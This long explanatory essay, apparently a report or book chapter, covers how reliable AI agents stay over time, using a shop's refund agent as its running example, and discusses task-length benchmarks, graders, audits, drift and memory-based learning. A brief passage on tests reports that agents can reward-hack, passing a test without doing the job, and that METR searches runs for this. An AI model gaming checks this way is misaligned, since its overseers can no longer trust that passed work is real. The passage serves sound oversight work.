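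On longer tasks, the formula underestimates success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. The formula squares the success rate when task length doubles, so it predicts 21% for the longer tasks. Researchers may hand over long tasks mainly when they expect the agent to manage them, which would raise the 35% figure. But Ord found a similar pattern in METR's data on people, who succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard implies about 6% for the 12-hour tasks.

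### Why the half-life fits badly

Both misfits could arise because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half 0.1%. The agent completes 64% of 100-minute tasks and 48% of 200-minute tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 41% of the 200-minute tasks (64% squared). The chance of failure per minute stays constant within each task, but the agent appears to become more dependable the longer it works because the longer successes come mostly from the easy half.

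By 2026, Ord had dropped the constant-hazard model and concluded that an agent's chance of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that METR's curves cannot support that conclusion, because a suitable mixture of tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard is constant. If it is constant within each task, an agent should succeed in two runs of a task as often as it succeeds in one run of a task twice as long. For four successes out of four, the 50% horizon should be a quarter of its usual length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. An agent that succeeds once is therefore more likely to succeed again than a constant hazard implies. This might be because the hazard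 rises within a task, or because the time a human needs is a loose guide to difficulty. Zhao concludes that telling these explanations apart would require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

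An operator who needs reliability should therefore pay more attention to the kind of task than to its length. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code to serve models. A half-life of two hours would imply a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, even though the agent may be able to do that task every time. Running a task several times can help show whether the agent does it reliably, though not very precisely. By the calculation behind the rule of three, six successes in six runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

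METR's tasks also suit agents better than most work does. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring and how few tasks punish a single mistake. Naam puts the 80% horizon in real use at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap from the 4-hour benchmark figure arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in it might need a tenth as long, but Naam's gaps are larger than tenfold. Real work is also messier than the benchmark tasks, and often no program can check whether it succeeded.

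### Tests, graders and human approval

Tests, graders and human approvers can stand in for the outcome by checking an agent's work before the episode ends, while the agent can still change it. In a long task, they can also catch an early mistake before it affects the later work that depends on it.

Of these checks, a *test* takes the least time and effort and is usually the most consistent. It can confirm that the refund amount matches the order, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down. A check on the amount wouldn't detect that the customer's photograph shows somebody else's grinder. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. METR also has to search runs for reward hacking, because an agent can pass a test without doing the job. It searches first with language models and keywords, then with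 several human reviewers.

A developer can use a second model as a *grader* for work that no simple program can score. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes such a feature, called "outcomes," in the company's service for running agents. The developer writes a rubric listing what good work must include. The grader compares the agent's output with the rubric and points out what needs to change, and the agent tries again. The grader works in its own context window, so it does not see the agent's reasoning and cannot be influenced by it. In Anthropic's tests, the feature raised task success by up to ten percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

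Despite its name, the feature supplies no outcome feedback. (The same service has another feature, "dreaming", that revises an agent's memory between sessions.) A grader for the refund agent could detect a missing refund date in the confirmation or a skipped identity check. If the rubric does not mention disputes and the grader has no tool to look them up, the grader will pass the grinder refund. A separate context window removes one source of shared error, but the grader and the agent may still lack the same facts. If both run on the same model, they may also misread a refund rule in the same way.

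Retrying works well when the agent can use the grader's comments to improve, but on a task the agent cannot do, each new draft gives the grader another chance to pass bad work by mistake. If a grader wrongly passes 20% of bad drafts and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five bad drafts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Limiting the number of retries and then handing the task to a person reduces this risk.

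*Human approval* adds knowledge that neither model has. A member of staff might recognise a customer's name from an earlier fraud, or see that a refund follows the rules but would be unfair. Approval is most useful just before an action that is hard to reverse, such as a payment. However, an approver who sees only the order and the conversation will approve the grinder refund too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

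Approval also takes a lot of staff time. At three minutes each, 10,000 refunds a month would take 500 hours. If 99 in every 100 refunds are fine, staff may stop reading them closely. The shop could reserve approval for large or unusual payments, but a run of small, ordinary-looking mistakes would then go through unchecked.

All of these checks are weakest where the goal is hardest to specify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its researchers score them. The researchers found none of them useful. A rubric could have required clear instructions and a working scoring program, but deciding whether an evaluation is worth running takes judgment.

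### When a task can do without outcome feedback

An agent can complete a long task reliably without outcome feedback if it can find its mistakes while they can still be undone, and if work that passes the checks is actually good. The length of a task is therefore a weak reason, by itself, to doubt that an agent can do it without such feedback. Moving a large program to a new version of a library might take a person weeks, but the compiler and a thorough set of tests can catch most mistakes file by file, and the agent can restore any file it has broken. A refund takes only a few steps, but it can turn out to be a mistake after the money has been sent, for a reason that appears nowhere in the conversation.

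The operator also needs evidence that the agent succeeds at this particular kind of task, from enough cases without a failure to satisfy the rule of three. Collecting that evidence requires outcomes, but the shop's engineers can receive them before the agent starts working on its own.

With a tool that shows open disputes, the agent could avoid paying customers like the grinder's owner twice, even if it never learned how a refund turned out. But the shop probably wouldn't have known to build the tool until the card issuer's notice arrived, and the tool will protect the shop only while disputes, refund rules and fraud keep working as they did then.

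## Decline over months in an agent that does not change

Suppose the shop builds the dispute tool, and its refund agent now handles 98% of cases correctly. A second argument against fixed agents is that this figure will fall even if nobody changes the agent, because the world around it does change. Lin and colleagues write that static models "inevitably degrade" in long use. Their example is an agent that computes response times from a cloud platform's logs. An update renames a field in the logs, and the next day the agent starts failing.

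Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* makes the milder complaint that a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. An agent can go for years without improving and still not get worse, depending on what changes around it.

### Four sources of drift

Behdin and colleagues distinguish four ways in which a deployed agent's world changes, one of which is through the agent's own actions. Suppose the refund agent asks for a photograph only when a claim exceeds $70. Customers tell each other about the threshold online, and claims for $69 become common. The agent still applies the same rule, but now receives more of the claims that the rule handles worst.

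Outside conditions also change, sometimes in a regular cycle and sometimes without warning. Returns surge every January, when people send back presents. A courier may change the format of its delivery scans, or a card issuer may give customers longer to dispute a charge.

The shop's goals can change while its customers and tools stay the same. If the shop decides that keeping regular customers matters more than limiting costs, some refusals that used to count as successes will now count as mistakes.

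Finally, the agent may meet situations it wasn't prepared for, such as a customer who sends an AI-generated photograph of a cracked jar. Behdin and colleagues worry especially about rare and very damaging events, which an agent may treat as impossible. Unfamiliar cases cause errors, but they lower the success rate over time only if they become more common or harder. If one case in a hundred is unfamiliar every month, the agent may fail at most of them and still have the same success rate in December as in January.

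### The argument for never-ending learning

Behdin and colleagues call a deployment *measurable* if the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find the best possible policy but still receives a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. They argue roughly as follows:

1. The real world is too complex for the agent to represent fully or to learn in a finite training period. No policy within its reach is the best one for every situation it will meet.
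2. The world also keeps changing in the four ways above, so a policy that was once good enough gets worse.
3. The agent still receives a reward that it can trust.
4. An agent that keeps adjusting to this reward can do better than one that settles on a single policy.
5. The best agents in measurable deployments therefore never stop learning, and designers should build agents that keep learning.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because even if no reachable policy is perfect, the agent's next change may not be an improvement. An agent that adjusts to misleading ratings can end up worse than one that stays as it is. The third premise rules such cases out, so the argument doesn't apply to an operator whose feedback is poor. The conclusion is also about the best possible learner, but an operator has to choose among the learners that exist. Behdin and colleagues point to working learners at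 Cursor and Lyft. They also accept that an agent that stays close to one policy can count as settled, because many jobs have an acceptable range of performance.

### The rusting pendulum

In an appendix, they test the argument on a toy problem. A rod hangs from a hinge, and the agent must raise it upright and keep it there by applying a turning force, or torque. At each step, the agent observes the rod's position and speed, chooses one of seven torques and receives the reward

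r = −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 A²)

Here θ is the rod's angle from upright, ω is its angular velocity and A is the torque. The reward is closest to zero when the rod stands upright and still. In the rusting version, friction at the hinge slows the rod by an amount b × ω, and b grows roughly with the square of time, so torques that used to raise the rod become too weak.

One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning, which imitates an agent that engineers retrain on a schedule. On the ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies matched the learner once the learner had mastered the task. On the rusting pendulum, the copies fell behind while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same pattern appeared across 30 runs.

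The experiment shows that conditions can drift faster than scheduled retraining can correct for, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose how fast the rust grew. The learner also received an accurate reward at every step, which the refund agent never does. Neither agent in the experiment could observe the friction. A fixed policy trained at many levels of friction might have coped if it had been given the current level, because it could have applied more torque when friction was high.

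### Checkers, rulebooks and slow results

Behdin and colleagues accept that some deployed agents do not need to learn. Their example is a checkers program that solved the game in 2007, so further learning would not improve its results. This is true only if the goal is to avoid losing, which is all the proof guarantees, because perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. An owner who wanted more wins against ordinary players could still have the program learn which drawn positions they tend to misplay. The closest equivalent in the shop is a check that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, which will work as well in ten years as it does today.

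An agent that looks up current rules is a harder case for their argument, because its behaviour can adjust as the world changes while its model stays fixed. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents that receive their business rules in their input. If a shop shortens its refund period from thirty days to fourteen, an employee edits the document and the agent applies the new period in its next conversation. The agent is still fixed, because the change did not come from its own episodes.

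When rules change, an agent that reads them in its prompt can do much better than one trained to know the old rules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained the model Qwen-3-32B to know an artificial set of business rules without having the document in its prompt. The best trained version succeeded on 47% of tasks. The researchers then substituted new rules. The untrained model, reading the rules in its prompt, succeeded on 53% of tasks, while the trained versions succeeded on at most 8%. When the new rules overrode only part of the old ones, the trained versions reached at most 25%. Each figure comes from a single run.

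But a rulebook covers only what somebody has written down correctly. *PolicyBank* (2026) uses errors that auditors found in a customer-service benchmark, where the expected action in some tasks contradicted the written policy. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated support manager who hands over the company's records, but the records omit a few rules that only the manager knows, and some of the documents contradict each other. Looking up the rules therefore helps an agent handle new goals well, provided that somebody records them. It does little about customers who adapt to the agent, or about a new kind of fraud that nobody has noticed.

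When results take years to arrive, they may be out of date by the time an agent can learn from them. For example, if an agent sets the price of ten-year guarantees on new roofs, its prices will become wrong as materials, weather and repair costs change. The best evidence about a price arrives years later, when the roof has leaked or lasted, and by then builders may be using other materials.

Behdin and colleagues suggest that an agent with long-delayed rewards may still learn from differences in the estimated value of the situations it passes through. For example, if a roof fails an inspection in its second year, the expected cost of the guarantee rises at once. But the insurer has to estimate the size of that rise from older roofs whose full history it knows. The researchers agree that an agent that receives no reward at all has nothing to learn from. Drift alone is therefore a weak reason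 to build a learning agent, because the agent also needs results that arrive while they still apply.

### Retraining and better general models

An operator might accept that agents go stale and simply update them from time to time. Suppose the refund agent's success rate falls by half a percentage point a month, and retraining every four months restores it to 98%. The average loss is half the monthly decline multiplied by the number of months between updates:

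0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1 percentage point

With 10,000 refunds a month, that averages 100 extra errors a month. Monthly retraining would reduce the number to 25. A learning agent is the better choice only if its own mistakes and the cost of supervising it add up to less than those 25 errors.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tested how much staleness affects performance, using prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They sorted the prompts by date into twelve periods and trained small models on the earlier ones. A language model then judged each model's answers to later prompts against those of a model whose training data included the later period.

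The models with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties. Leaving out ties, models with fresher data won about 54% of the time, a modest advantage that tended to grow with the age of the older data. The study's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, comes mostly from models that were given prompts from a different group of users or a different region, which lost about 88% of the time. This suggests that a shop's agent is likely to do worse after the shop opens in a new country than after a few months without an update.

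Some evidence also suggests that general models decline less over time than specialised ones. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop in six designs each, most of them from different eras of the web, with the same content and tasks. Without special training, the small model Qwen-3 4B succeeded on 18% to 23% of tasks in every design when reading the pages as text. After training on the oldest design alone, it scored 23.0% on that design but 9.7% on a modern one. Training on five designs raised its success on the unseen sixth to 29.7%.

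The agent's input also matters. A related model that worked from labelled screenshots ranged from under 3% in one design to 21% in another. All of these agents failed at most of their tasks, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. A better general model would probably handle a redesigned website, but it would still lack the information that a fraud ring had discovered this shop last week.

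### When the provider changes the agent

Most operators reach their model through an *endpoint*, a provider's address to which their software sends requests. An agent can therefore change even when its operator has done nothing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers update weights, safety policies and the surrounding infrastructure without changing the endpoint.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this seems to happen. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even without a change to the model, so the researchers flagged a change only when the average shifted far more than usual.

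The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year of tracking. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which users might expect to be especially stable. The other 160 endpoints showed no change, including all 19 of OpenAI's. The method can detect that a model's output has changed, but not whether it has become worse. It works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, as about a quarter of the endpoints on one large marketplace did.

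Anthropic has documented two real declines. In one, described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after an unrelated change to load balancing. The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

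The second decline affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users had reported very different symptoms because each change affected a different part of the traffic at different times.

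In both episodes, the users' work stayed the same, and the agent got worse because its maker had changed something. There is much less direct evidence of a deployed agent gradually performing worse while its model and harness stay the same. That could be because such decline is usually small, or because few operators measure success well enough to see it.

### How an operator keeps a fixed agent reliable

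The most dependable method is a *sampled audit*, in which staff investigate a random selection of finished cases, including refusals. The difficulty is the number of cases. To compare an earlier success rate p₁ with a later rate p₂, the operator needs roughly this many judged episodes in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a fall from 98% to 96%, which doubles the agent's error rate, requires about 1,140 episodes in each period.

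If the shop audits 100 refunds a month, it needs more than eleven months of cases from before the fall and as many from after it. If it handles 10,000 refunds a month, the decline will have caused over 2,200 extra errors by then. A shop that knew its earlier rate precisely would need only about 480 new cases, but collecting them would still take nearly five months. Detecting a fall to 90% would take only about 135 cases from each period. If the shop could record the outcome of every refund automatically, it would collect the 1,140 cases needed for each period in three and a half days, but it would have to wait another three weeks for card disputes to be decided.

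An *alarm* can give an earlier warning because it updates after every case. In a cumulative sum chart, for example, the shop adds 0.97 to a running total for each failure and subtracts 0.03 for each success, but the total never goes below zero. While the agent succeeds 98% of the time, the total tends to fall towards zero. At 96%, it climbs by about one for every hundred audited cases. The shop investigates when the total passes a set limit. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

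Alarms can also track signals that need no audit, such as tool errors, the average refund or the share of claims the agent refuses. These would quickly reveal a renamed field in the courier's data, but they are less reliable for failures with no obvious signs. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studied decline within long conversations, a much shorter timescale. It found that a measure of the answers' consistency rose for a while and fell only long after most of the accuracy had been lost. None of the drift alarms in the study passed its tests.

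How much customers' prompts change is a poor guide to how much an agent's performance will decline. In Seegmiller and Preum's data, prompts differed more between periods than between user groups on the main measure, yet changing the user group harmed performance far more.

*Scheduled re-testing* means running the regression tests at set intervals as well as after each change to the agent. It is good at catching changes the provider makes. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatic gates that block a model update if it fails the operator's own tests. But stored cases can't reveal that the world has changed. If neither the agent nor the test has changed, the agent will pass as often as it did a year ago, apart from random variation, even if its answers no longer suit customers.

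Tests that use live data avoid this problem, but their stored answers go out of date. In *WebFovea* (2026), a study of agents on live websites, the reference answers to 13 of 100 test tasks no longer matched the site or used a different definition from it. An agent that read the current page correctly would have failed those tasks. The shop therefore has to keep replacing old test cases with ones from recent audits for as long as it uses the agent.

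## Learning through memory and instructions, with the model unchanged

The shop learns from its audits which refunds went wrong, but somebody still has to change the agent. A learning agent can make the change itself, and the quickest way is to alter the text or code around the model without changing the model's weights. In Lin and colleagues' formula, this changes S and leaves θ fixed. The new behaviour can start with the next customer because the model doesn't need retraining.

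### One lesson, from the notice to the next customer

Suppose the refund agent has a memory like the one in Tablan and colleagues' banking experiment. The episode is the grinder refund, and the feedback is the card issuer's notice, which arrives three weeks later. The shop's software matches the notice to the ticket, and a staff member adds that the agent should have asked about disputes. The harness then shows the agent the old conversation and this correction.

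The agent now writes a lesson. In the banking experiment, the harness asked for one sentence that pairs a situation with an action. Here it could be:

WHEN a customer wants a refund on a card payment, THEN ask whether they have disputed the charge before calling the payment tool.

If the feedback had been only a verdict, the lesson could only have been a warning, such as "WHEN a customer reports damaged goods, do NOT refund at once". That warning fits the grinder case but would delay hundreds of proper refunds.

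The harness stores the lesson under a title and a search question, phrased as the agent might ask it during a later conversation. The lesson leaves out the customer's name and order number. If the lesson lacks a decisive detail from the correction, such as the name of a tool, the harness does not save it and lists what is missing. If the memory already holds the same lesson, the harness adds the new case to it as further evidence.

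In May, a customer writes that his kettle arrived without a lid. Before acting, the agent searches its memory and receives the lessons that best match its query. Retrieval can easily fail here because the customer doesn't mention a dispute. If the lesson is stored under the question "What if the customer has disputed the charge?", the agent will probably miss it. The question "What should I check before refunding a card payment?" would work better.

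With the lesson in its context, the agent asks about disputes, finds out that the customer has one open, and holds the refund until the issuer decides. Its weights have not changed since April. Afterwards it can rate the lesson as useful, which makes the lesson rank higher in later searches.

The cycle works only if all four steps succeed: matching the notice, writing the lesson, finding it and following it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a mistake changes how the agent handles the next similar case about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

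### What the agent rewrites

*Reflexion* (2023) described an early version of this cycle. Its agent turned a verdict or a score into a short written summary, then read the summary before its next attempt. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, this raised the success rate by 22 percentage points over strong baseline methods in 12 rounds. The agent was retrying the same tasks, so the result doesn't show whether a lesson from one task helps with another.

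*ReasoningBank* is meant for a stream of different tasks. It stores strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures as lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. When a new task arrives, the harness converts its text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and finds the earlier tasks with the most similar embeddings. It adds their lessons to the agent's instructions for that episode only.

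On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, this method raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. Two other models gained 7.2 and 4.6 points. Part of the improvement came from lessons drawn from failures. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. A rival method that stores successful routines dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when the researchers added failures to its memory. A record of a failed attempt apparently helps only if it is marked as a warning and comes with an explanation of what went wrong.

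Instead of retrieving lessons, a harness can rewrite the instructions that the agent reads in every episode. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, do this by trial and selection. Their method keeps a pool of versions of the instructions and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a version and runs the agent with it on a few training tasks.
2. A language model reads the instructions, the record of each run, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. It then proposes a revision.
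3. The agent repeats the same tasks with the revised instructions. If the score does not improve, the method discards the revision.
4. If the score improves, the revision joins the pool and the method tests it on a separate set of tasks.

The method chooses which version to build on from those that do best on at least one task, and favours those that do best on many. This keeps an unusual version that solves a problem the others fail, which would be lost if the search always built on the version with the best average.

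The instructions for one system that answers questions by searching twice began as a single line telling the model to produce a query. The final version was a page long and told the model to search for whatever the first search had missed. It gave the example that if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

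Agrawal and colleagues compared their method, GEPA, on six tasks with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GEPA scored 6% higher on average and used up to 35 times fewer attempts. GRPO reduces each attempt to a score, whereas in GEPA the model that revises the instructions can read why an attempt failed.

The broadest changes are to the code of the harness, the program that decides what a model stores, retrieves and sees. In *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes new versions of another model's harness. Before writing each version, it can read the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier one. A typical run tests about 60 versions over 20 rounds. In the most demanding setting, the coding agent read a median of 82 files per round.

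On a text-classification problem, the coding agent wrote much more accurate versions when it could read the full logs. The median version reached 34.6% accuracy when the agent saw only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had the full logs. The summaries presumably left out the details that would have explained the failures.

On held-out test data, the best harness averaged 48.6% accuracy over three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% at predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, but fell from 16% to 14% on a chemistry dataset.

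With retrieved lessons, the refund agent would see the dispute question only when a search finds it, while rewritten instructions would include it in every conversation. Edited code could also block the payment tool until the customer has answered. A memory of lessons can grow from live conversations alone, but GEPA and Meta-Harness have to run each candidate version on tasks they can score. The shop can't replay a real customer, so to use either method it would need simulated customers or stored cases that include what happened afterwards.

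### Reorganising memory between sessions

An agent that adds lessons after every episode will eventually accumulate duplicate and contradictory lessons. Anthropic sells Claude Managed Agents, which includes a process called *dreaming* for tidying them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that the memory consists of ordinary files that several agents can share.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes dreaming, in which a model reads a memory store and transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. Over a few minutes or hours, it writes a new store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries with the latest value and adding patterns it found across the sessions. The original store stays unchanged, so a developer can review the new one and discard it. Developers can also let dreaming update the memory automatically.

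Reading many sessions together can reveal mistakes that no single conversation would. If ten refund agents each forget to check the delivery date once, a dream could find the pattern. But a dream's inputs are the memory store, the transcripts and optional instructions, with no separate input for outcomes. Unless the shop writes the card issuer's notice into the memory store, dreaming could turn the grinder transcript into a lesson that paying at once works well.

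Customers report large benefits. According to Anthropic, completion rates for the legal AI company Harvey's agents rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests of dreaming. That means the agents had completed about 17% of the test tasks at most before the improvement. Anthropic also quotes the retailer Rakuten as saying that its agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory. Neither account describes the tasks or specifies whether they repeated earlier ones.

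### When the same requests come back

Over the four rounds of 97 tasks in the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory. Verdicts raised this to 10.3% (1.6 times the baseline) and corrections to 17.0% (2.6 times).

Without memory, the model failed all four attempts at 84 of the tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once, and with verdicts it solved 5. The model would also have solved a few of the 84 by luck in a second set of attempts without memory, so the 5 are weak evidence that verdicts help, but luck is unlikely to account for the 22 solved with corrections.

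The models solved more tasks as the memory filled. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23 in the next three. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 tasks to 48.

The agent learned more from corrections than from verdicts, but it was less consistent afterwards. After solving a task in one round, it solved the task again in the next round 65% of the time with corrections and 88% of the time with verdicts. An agent that gets only verdicts can store a solution only after finding it unaided, so it probably succeeds mostly on tasks it finds easy.

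Corrections often did not lead to success. By the fourth round, the harness had shown Mistral Large the right actions after every failure, but the model still failed 74 of the 97 tasks. To succeed, it had to search for the rule, recognise that the rule fitted the customer's situation and carry out every action correctly.

The lessons also helped a different model. When Mistral Large was given the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, it succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, far more than with its own lessons. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with the memory Mistral Large had written. An operator who switches to a new model may therefore keep much of what the old one learned.

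The recurring tasks and near-perfect feedback favoured the learning agent, and the researchers ran each condition only once. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system used in the experiment, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. But they released their code and data for others to check.

Because the tasks recurred, the memory may simply have stored answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that each conversation was new and the simulated customer behaved somewhat differently every time, so the agent had to recognise a familiar situation. The test reasonably represents a business where similar problems come back, but it doesn't measure how well the lessons carry over to new kinds of task.

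### When the tasks are new

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* They ran ReasoningBank, GEPA and Meta-Harness with Gemini 3.6 Flash on streams of tasks that changed along the way. Each stream was divided into blocks of 50 training tasks, and each block drew on one group of tasks. The agent received a verdict after each task but no notice when a new block began. After every block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on other tasks from all the groups in the stream.

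They built four streams. In one, the topic changed from one database to another while the job of writing queries stayed the same. Another kept the same tools but required a different workflow. A third moved between unrelated kinds of work, from simulated science experiments to tool use to databases. The last combined all three changes.

By the end of the streams, the agents' scores had risen by an average of 3.7 percentage points with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. When only the topic changed, scores ended 1.7 points lower with GEPA and 1.5 lower with Meta-Harness, but 0.3 higher with ReasoningBank. Each database had its own conventions, and what the agent learned about one could mislead it about the next.

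The researchers divide the result into two parts. *Plasticity* is how much an agent improves on a group of tasks while training on it. Let B(k) be its starting accuracy on group k, and let A(k) be its accuracy at the end of that group's block. For K groups,

P = (1/K) × Σ [A(k) − B(k)]

*Stability* measures the harm that a group suffers while the agent trains on the others. It has two components. Interference, I(k), is the average amount by which accuracy on a group is below its starting level before that group's block begins. Forgetting, F(k), is the fall from the end of its block to the end of the stream. Then

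S = −(1/K) × Σ [I(k) + F(k)]

Improvements outside a group's own block do not count towards S, so its highest possible value is zero.

| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 6.2 | −4.3 | 3.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | −1.9 | 2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | −2.1 | 1.4 |

*Averages over the four streams, in percentage points.*

GEPA improved the most on new tasks but also lost the most performance on earlier ones, because every rule it wrote applied to every later task. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between plasticity and stability, though not a strict one, since Meta-Harness did slightly worse than ReasoningBank on both. Meta-Harness accepted an edit only if it improved accuracy on the current group of tasks, and on two streams this check rejected at least half of the edits. But the check used no tasks from earlier groups, so it could not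 detect edits that lowered accuracy on them.

### Two workflows that need opposite behaviour

The changed workflow shows how the losses happen. In the first group of tasks, the user left out a detail that the agent needed to ask for. In the second group, the user supplied everything, and an unnecessary question counted against the agent. Similarly, if a customer with three recent orders writes "please refund my order", the refund agent should ask which one. If she gives the order number, it should proceed with the refund.

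At first, the agent asked for missing details in about 5% of the episodes that required it. Training on the first group with GEPA raised this rate to 29.8% and accuracy on that group by 15.5 points. Training on the second group then taught the agent to act without asking. The rate of questions fell to 11.2%, and the first group's accuracy gain shrank to 2.5 points. The second group gained 6.5 points, so plasticity was (15.5 + 6.5)/2 = 11.0, while the average final gain was (2.5 + 6.5)/2 = 4.5.

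Meta-Harness made an even sharper reversal on the combined stream. In three files, it had written a rule against acting on incomplete requests. A later edit overwrote all three with instructions to use the tools immediately, and the rate of questions fell from 60.8% to 8.5%.

ReasoningBank keeps old lessons when it adds new ones, but its gain on the first group still shrank from 12.5 points to 4.5. By the end, it retrieved a lesson from the wrong group in 52% of the episodes that called for a question. The two groups used the same tools and nearly the same wording, so requests were about as similar across groups as within them, and a stricter similarity threshold would not have separated the groups.

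One rule could cover both groups: ask if a necessary detail is missing, and otherwise act. In Tablan and colleagues' harness, when a new lesson looks like an old one but prescribes a different action, the agent has to merge them into a single rule that states when each action applies. This works only if the agent has retrieved the old lesson when it writes the new one. Tablan and colleagues did not test this merging requirement on its own.

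Besides conflicts, condensing instructions can cause forgetting. On the combined stream, GEPA condensed seven sections about databases, totaling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034 characters. A 4-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared by the end. On the stream of unrelated work, GEPA happened to add new sections and keep the old ones word for word, with no forgetting.

Mixing the groups together did not solve the problem either. GEPA's final gain dropped from 5.8 points to 0.9 when tasks from the combined stream arrived in random order.

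### Why the two studies differ so much

A success rate 2.6 times the baseline sounds far better than a gain of 3.7 points, partly because the starting rates differ. Mistral Large started from 6.4%, so its 1.6-fold improvement from verdicts was 3.9 points, about the same as GEPA's average gain. Chen and colleagues' agents started from around 62%, so they could not have improved 2.6-fold. They also received only verdicts, whereas corrections added 10.6 points for Mistral Large and 14.9 for Claude Sonnet 5.

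The larger reason is that the banking tasks were repeated, unlike Chen and colleagues' test tasks. Tablan and colleagues' data support this explanation, because lessons from other tasks hardly helped. Each round went through all 97 tasks before the next began, so late in the first round the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks. Yet with corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in that round, compared with 6 without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26, compared with 22. The big improvements came only when an agent met a task for the second, third or fourth time.

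Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each banking task depends on its own rule. The refund agent's lesson about disputes is more widely useful because it applies to anyone who paid by card. A few recurring situations may also cause many of a shop's failures.

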